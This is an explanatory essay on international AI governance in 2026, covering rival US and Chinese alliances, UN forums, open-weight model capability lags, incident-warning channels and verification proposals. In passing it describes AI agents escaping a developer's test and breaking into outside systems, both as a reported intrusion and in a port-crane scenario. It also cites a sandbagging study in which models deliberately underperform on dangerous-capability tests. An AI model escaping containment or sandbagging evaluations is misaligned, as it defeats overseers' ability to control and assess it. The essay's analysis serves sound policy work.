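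The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI models, chips and the minerals needed to make them. Its members, which include Japan, Australia and South Korea, sign a legally non-binding declaration. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, they can share in investment opportunities in AI projects. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said at the group's second summit, in Washington on 25 June, that governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction. Thirty-five governments signed a wider statement on AI opportunity there.

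Pax Silica is closer in form to a minilateral group, and WAICO to a multilateral forum. The difference is smaller in Ruggie's sense of "multilateral", because each serves its founding state's technology policy. Washington wants its partners to depend less on Chinese minerals and models, while Beijing wants more countries to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Fu told the Security Council that "exclusive small circles", a reference to Pax Silica, force countries to pick sides.

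### Kazakhstan in both

Reuters reported in August that Washington was about to tell countries to pick sides in the AI race. It had seen a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. The Straits Times' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, which carries the Reuters report, quotes the draft as saying that Pax Silica membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives". The letter did not mention China, but an American official confirmed the aim to Reuters.

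Some headlines claimed more than the report supported. The draft letter had no date, Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it or whether officials would change it first, and the State Department would not discuss it. By December there appeared to be no public record that any government had received it.

Kazakhstan was the only country known to belong to both groups. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, and signed the Shanghai agreement three weeks later. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the World AI Conference. In September he also signed the Nordic leaders' appeal.

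*Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that Kazakhstan needs suppliers from both sides because it doesn't make the core technology it wants, and that it also wants a say in the rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that membership of Pax Silica is worth 5 to Kazakhstan and membership of WAICO is worth 3. If Washington makes it choose, Kazakhstan stays in Pax Silica and gives up WAICO, unless Beijing raises its offer above 5. Washington would then have to improve its own terms or lose Kazakhstan.

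Expelling Kazakhstan from Pax Silica would also hurt the United States. Kazakhstan has large reserves of critical minerals, and the point of Pax Silica is to obtain such minerals from outside China. If expelled, Kazakhstan would have more reason to sell them to Beijing. This may explain why it was still in both groups in late October, when RUSI found that it was the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories that also belonged to WAICO.

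Neither membership would help Kazakhstan much in an AI incident. If AI agents from a Californian or Chinese laboratory got into the computers that run its power grid, Pax Silica might help it buy new equipment and WAICO might one day train its engineers. But neither group's public description mentions a duty to warn Kazakhstan. The Nordic appeal calls for governments to share incident reports but does not specify how.

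The European Union may be the next to face the choice. It has joined Pax Silica, and in October China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to Zerkalo's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, which cites a Brussels news outlet. Washington would lose far more by expelling the EU than by expelling Kazakhstan, so its threat would be less credible.

### Are these forums slow and empty?

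The UN forums are slow. Governments agreed in September 2024 to hold the Dialogue, but took nearly two years to meet. They met for two days in Geneva and will wait ten months for the next two-day meeting. The bilateral record is no better. The United States and China let 28 months pass between their first formal session on AI and what Beijing counts as the first session of the new dialogue. A bilateral channel can move quickly when both leaders want a result, as in September 2026, but it can also go unused for years.

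The criticism that these forums lack substance is harder to answer. None of the five forums outside the Security Council has imposed a duty on a developer, and the Council itself produced no resolution. According to the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on human rights in technology, participants in a Geneva workshop held the week of the Dialogue concluded that these forums had created places to exchange views but had not shown how anyone's contribution affects the results. The Center on International Cooperation's analysis traces the difficulty to the Dialogue's main strength, its inclusion of every country, which gives it legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the lowest common denominator.

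Still, the Panel supplies facts that a small government could not gather alone. A Kenyan official deciding whether to let AI agents run a payment system can read an assessment that neither an American company nor a Chinese ministry wrote. If Kenya later demands that the supplier report incidents, it can cite the same evidence as Norway or Singapore, which makes it easier for these countries to make the same demand. But the assessment will be only as good as the information developers choose to release, and because the Panel reports once a year, it will often be behind on what they are doing.

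Legitimacy matters most when a rule burdens people who did not cause the problem. If the United States and China agreed to restrict open-weight models, hospitals and universities in poorer countries would lose tools they rely on. Their governments would have good reason to look for ways around a rule they had no part in making, and copies of the models would be easy to find. The Dialogue gives these governments a place to object before such a rule exists. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call it a rare opportunity while other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. The Dialogue would be more useful if the two governments most able to make such a rule had to answer the objections, but its mandate does not require them to.

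These forums could also produce a text that absent powers join later. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine ban and suffered little for it. But the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, and eventually every state joined. An AI treaty would probably need a similar penalty, such as a rule that members buy models only from developers that meet its testing standard. The countries behind the Nordic appeal include Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain, and the European Commission already polices a market that American developers don't want to lose. They could impose such a penalty if they are prepared to risk American tariffs in return.

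## Risks that two-party deals leave uncovered

A rule that members buy models only from developers that meet a testing standard puts pressure on companies that want to sell, but it does much less about a model that anyone can download for free. A US-China deal limited to closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, would have the same weakness.

### How long closed models stay ahead

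The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. None of this helps much once someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model. So a deal to prevent misuse of closed models works only while open-weight models lag behind them.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by four months on average. It compared models on an index that combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the time since the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better.

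The test for catching up is generous. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. If the open model's main score has to be strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, which is above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025).

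Epoch thinks its method may still understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But private tests can also overstate it, according to the post, because testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

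*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, separately estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyberattacks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also has models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

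AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-protected company. The estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in ability that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Tests since then have not shown that the gap has closed. An October entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months, but Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap widened. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at attacking software. The leading models have been improving so quickly that a model only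 a few months behind can be much less capable.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that developers must check the identity of anyone who uses a closed model to look for software flaws, and a hospital needs six months to replace a vulnerable system. If open models take seven months to catch up with closed ones, the hospital has a month to spare. If they take four, attackers can avoid the identity checks by using open models, and the hospital is exposed for two months.

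Attackers can also work out a software flaw by studying its fix, because open-source developers often publish the fix's code before the updated program reaches users. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker therefore doesn't always need a model good enough to find the flaw unaided.

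A deal on closed models would do more against accidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, because those agents escaped from a developer's own test. Sealing such tests would help even if a rival published a similar model the next day, but it would not seal tests run by people who download that model. According to the formula for the chance of an incident in any host country, each capable open release can raise the risk in countries that signed no deal.

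A deal between the United States and China could also bind most developers of open-weight models, because the two countries host most of them. The leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's data include those of the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish the weights of some of their smaller models. France's Mistral is an exception.

The United States and China show little sign of wanting a deal that covers open-weight models. In July Xi strengthened his commitment to China's open-source strategy, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews do not appear to cover open models so far. A deal would also come too late for models already published, because nobody can recall the copies.

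Poorer countries would lose, among other things, access to low-priced models. AISI estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model made less progress. Transformer considers the release of Kimi K3 reasonable because the model probably lacks the dangerous cyber abilities of Mythos. By that reasoning, the two governments could agree to a narrower deal that restricts only models above a certain level.

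### A warning that stops at two governments

Suppose that in June 2027 a Chinese developer's AI agents escape during a test and break into a program that ports in Shanghai, Long Beach and Mombasa use to schedule their cranes. Beijing warns Washington through the incident channel and asks it to keep the flaw secret until the manufacturer has a fix. Each government quietly tells its own ports to disconnect the program, but nobody tells Kenya. Nine days later a criminal group finds the same flaw and uses it to stop the cranes in Mombasa.

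The channel would have done what its founders wanted, and Kenya might never learn that two governments had known about the flaw.

*AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an opinion piece in India's Tribune, warns that the two powers will settle what counts as an "incident" and present the definition to everyone else as fact. If an incident means damage to American or Chinese infrastructure, nothing that happens in the Kenyan port of Mombasa would count. The piece argues that India, which belongs to Pax Silica but has stayed out of China's WAICO, should use the rivalry between the two powers to influence the definitions now.

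Defenders of the channel can reply that it may exist only because it is closed. To show that an intrusion was an accident, a government might have to hand over logs and explain what its developer was testing, which it is unlikely to do in front of the whole United Nations. Singer would not want even the two governments to tell each other how they try to get models to reveal sensitive data, or to share specialist knowledge fed into biology models.

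Telling more governments also raises the chance of a leak. If each extra government has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw before the fix is ready, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is 6% for the three governments whose ports are most exposed, 33% for 20 governments, and 98% for 190.

So the reply justifies keeping Kenya out of the conversation but not withholding a warning, because "Disconnect the crane program tonight" reveals neither the flaw nor the source. Under a 2015 directive, American intelligence agencies already have to warn intended victims of planned killings and kidnappings, including foreigners, with exceptions to protect sources. In March 2024 Washington warned Russia that extremists were planning an attack in Moscow. Putin dismissed the public warnings as blackmail, and days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall there.

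Nuclear accident reporting offers a multilateral precedent too. In April 1986 the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors had picked up the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a state to notify other countries if a nuclear accident on its territory may affect them. Other countries can detect fallout even if the government responsible stays silent, but a withheld software warning may leave no trace. Washington and Beijing could partly make up for this by publishing, a year after each incident, the dates on which they notified the affected countries.

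### When separate deals conflict

If Kenya instead made separate arrangements with Washington, Beijing and several developers, it might get its warnings, but the arrangements could conflict. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) studied this problem in other fields before any of the current AI deals existed. It calls governance fragmented when several institutions cover one subject with different members and scope, and often different rules.

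Their clearest example comes from the ozone treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and so became a problem for the climate treaties. Governments took almost thirty years to agree on an amendment to phase them down. An AI developer could face a similar conflict much sooner. If Australian law required the developer to report a flaw at once while an agreement with Washington classified the same flaw as secret, the developer would have to break either the law or the agreement.

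Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, or choosing the most favourable venue, which Benvenisti and Downs accuse powerful states of doing. When a UN trade body tried to deal with intellectual property, richer countries pushed the subject towards other organisations and eventually the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. With AI, a developer could submit its model to whichever national institute has the least demanding tests and advertise the result elsewhere. A state could join the group with the fewest duties. Cihon and colleagues found an early sign of forum shopping among leading AI companies, which had joined an OECD expert group but seemed to give UN meetings less priority. This is weak evidence, because skipping a discussion is different from evading a rule.

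Competition between forums doesn't always lower standards. The Indian Express's *AI global governance needs China to sign on* recounts how UN talks on computer security split in 2018 into a Russian-sponsored group open to all members and an American-backed group of experts. In 2021 both reaffirmed the same 11 voluntary norms. The split didn't weaken the norms, but no one gained the means to enforce them.

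A single world body for AI would avoid some of these conflicts, and Cihon and colleagues give several reasons to hesitate before creating one:

- It could take too long. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 had 125 parties and needed 91 months for a cut of 38%, although its agenda was also much harder.
- It might have to choose between many members and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a vote in the Senate, and the United States later left anyway.
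- It would give lobbyists one target. On the other hand, only rich governments and companies can afford to send people to a dozen separate forums.
- If it worked badly, it could block better efforts. Cihon and colleagues think locking in a poor design could be worse than having no central body.

They also describe how separate deals can merge. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and many regional, bilateral and sectoral treaties took decades to come together in the World Trade Organization. They advised waiting and watching whether AI institutions contradict each other, coordinate, and fill the gaps between them. As of late 2026, the institutions appear to be doing worst at filling the gaps. Britain can test only what developers give it, Europe has no reporting duty for unreleased models, and nobody is required to warn Kenya.

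### What an inspector could check

How far governments can go beyond sharing information depends on what they can verify. The most developed idea is to monitor the specialised chips that developers use in large numbers to train models. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) sets out a scheme in which software built into the chips would occasionally save a copy of the model being trained. Developers would keep records of how they trained it, and inspectors would check that the records could have produced the saved copies. Governments would also track chip sales, so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

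In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about verification. They describe six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. An inspector who combined several could catch a cheat who had defeated one. But many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined government. The paper also covers only projects that use thousands of high-end chips.

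A fixed limit on training computation is a serious problem when applied to open-weight models, because it would miss increasingly capable models every year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates 9.7 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek V4-Pro, just under the limit, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi used little more than a quarter of the computation used to train the original GPT-4 of 2023, yet it scores 148 on Epoch's capability index and GPT-4 scores 126. Lowering the limit would mean inspecting many more data centres.

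Inspectors could learn little from chip records about whether a developer had sealed its test environment or whether a government had passed on a warning. They would need access to the developer's staff and network logs to check the test environment, and cooperation from both governments to check the warning.

During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and exchanges of missile data. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite this as a precedent for their recommendation that the United States and China exchange testing methods. The two governments could likewise develop verification tools together before agreeing on any rule that needs them.

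### Four ways to join the channels

The main proposals for combining two-party and multilateral talks differ in who moves first, and in what other countries get while they wait.

| Proposal | Who has to agree first | What other countries get in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| A US-China core that others enter later | Washington and Beijing | Whatever the two choose to share |
| A treaty that takes effect at a threshold | States that host developers near the threshold | Little, until a model reaches it |
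| A coalition of middle powers | Perhaps twenty governments | Shared incident reports and common tests, for members |
| National laws, joint reporting and checks on computing power | Individual legislatures | Protection in stages, as each law passes |

Singer accepts that the United States and China can't make AI safe on their own, but thinks they have to build the foundation for a global conversation. He would start with how to test models for extreme risks. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

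Bringing other countries into a two-party deal is the step most likely to fail, because two countries can exchange testing methods without anyone else's signature, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed other countries to sign. A duty to test before release would also be hard to verify. The joint examination of Kimi K3 shows that foreign institutes can find a Chinese model's weaknesses, but not whether the developer had looked for them first.

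*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, proposes a treaty that would require audits of AI development above a set amount of computing power. A network of national safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. Governments might find such a treaty easier to sign while its restrictions still seem distant. But once a developer approaches the threshold, its government has the most to lose by applying the rule, so the treaty would probably break down at that point.

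Computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do, as the Kimi figures show, but direct tests of ability can be manipulated. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues got models to score poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on harmless ones. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold could try the same method, so inspectors would need enough access to look for it.

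The opinion piece in The Indian Express proposes that middle powers build an arrangement that the United States and China can join later. The Nordic leaders' call for control of frontier models comes closest to starting one. The members could test any model that developers sell or publish in their countries. Without permission, they could not inspect training in California or Hangzhou, and whistleblowers are probably the only approach described by Baker and colleagues that they could use.

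The hardest step would be getting Washington and Beijing to join. The coalition would have some leverage besides its markets, because the Netherlands signed the Nordic appeal and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that make the most advanced chips. But if the Dutch government withheld these machines from American chipmakers' suppliers, it would start a far larger dispute than the one over AI safety. The United States might well stay out and wait for members to buy its models anyway.

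The same Indian Express piece sets out a layered plan. Countries with frontier developers would pass binding laws, and systems that reached agreed capability levels would be tested before release. Governments would have to report incidents across borders, and a scientific panel would establish the facts. International inspections, based on monitoring computing power, would apply only to the most capable systems.

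The plan could fail at the first layer in the United States, because Trump prefers voluntary promises and Congress has not passed a binding law for frontier developers. The inspection layer would have to wait for the technology that Baker and colleagues say is missing. Reporting is easier to start, and victims can do some of the checking. If a ministry finds an intrusion in its logs but has received no report, it knows that someone failed to notice the intrusion or chose not to report it.

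This proposal looks the most practical, because each layer is useful even if the next one fails. Australia could start with the bill it expects to introduce in early 2027. The bill could require any developer doing business in Australia to report an incident to the Australian government and to every other government whose systems the developer's agents have entered. OpenAI has already promised to notify victims immediately, so it would struggle to object to the principle.
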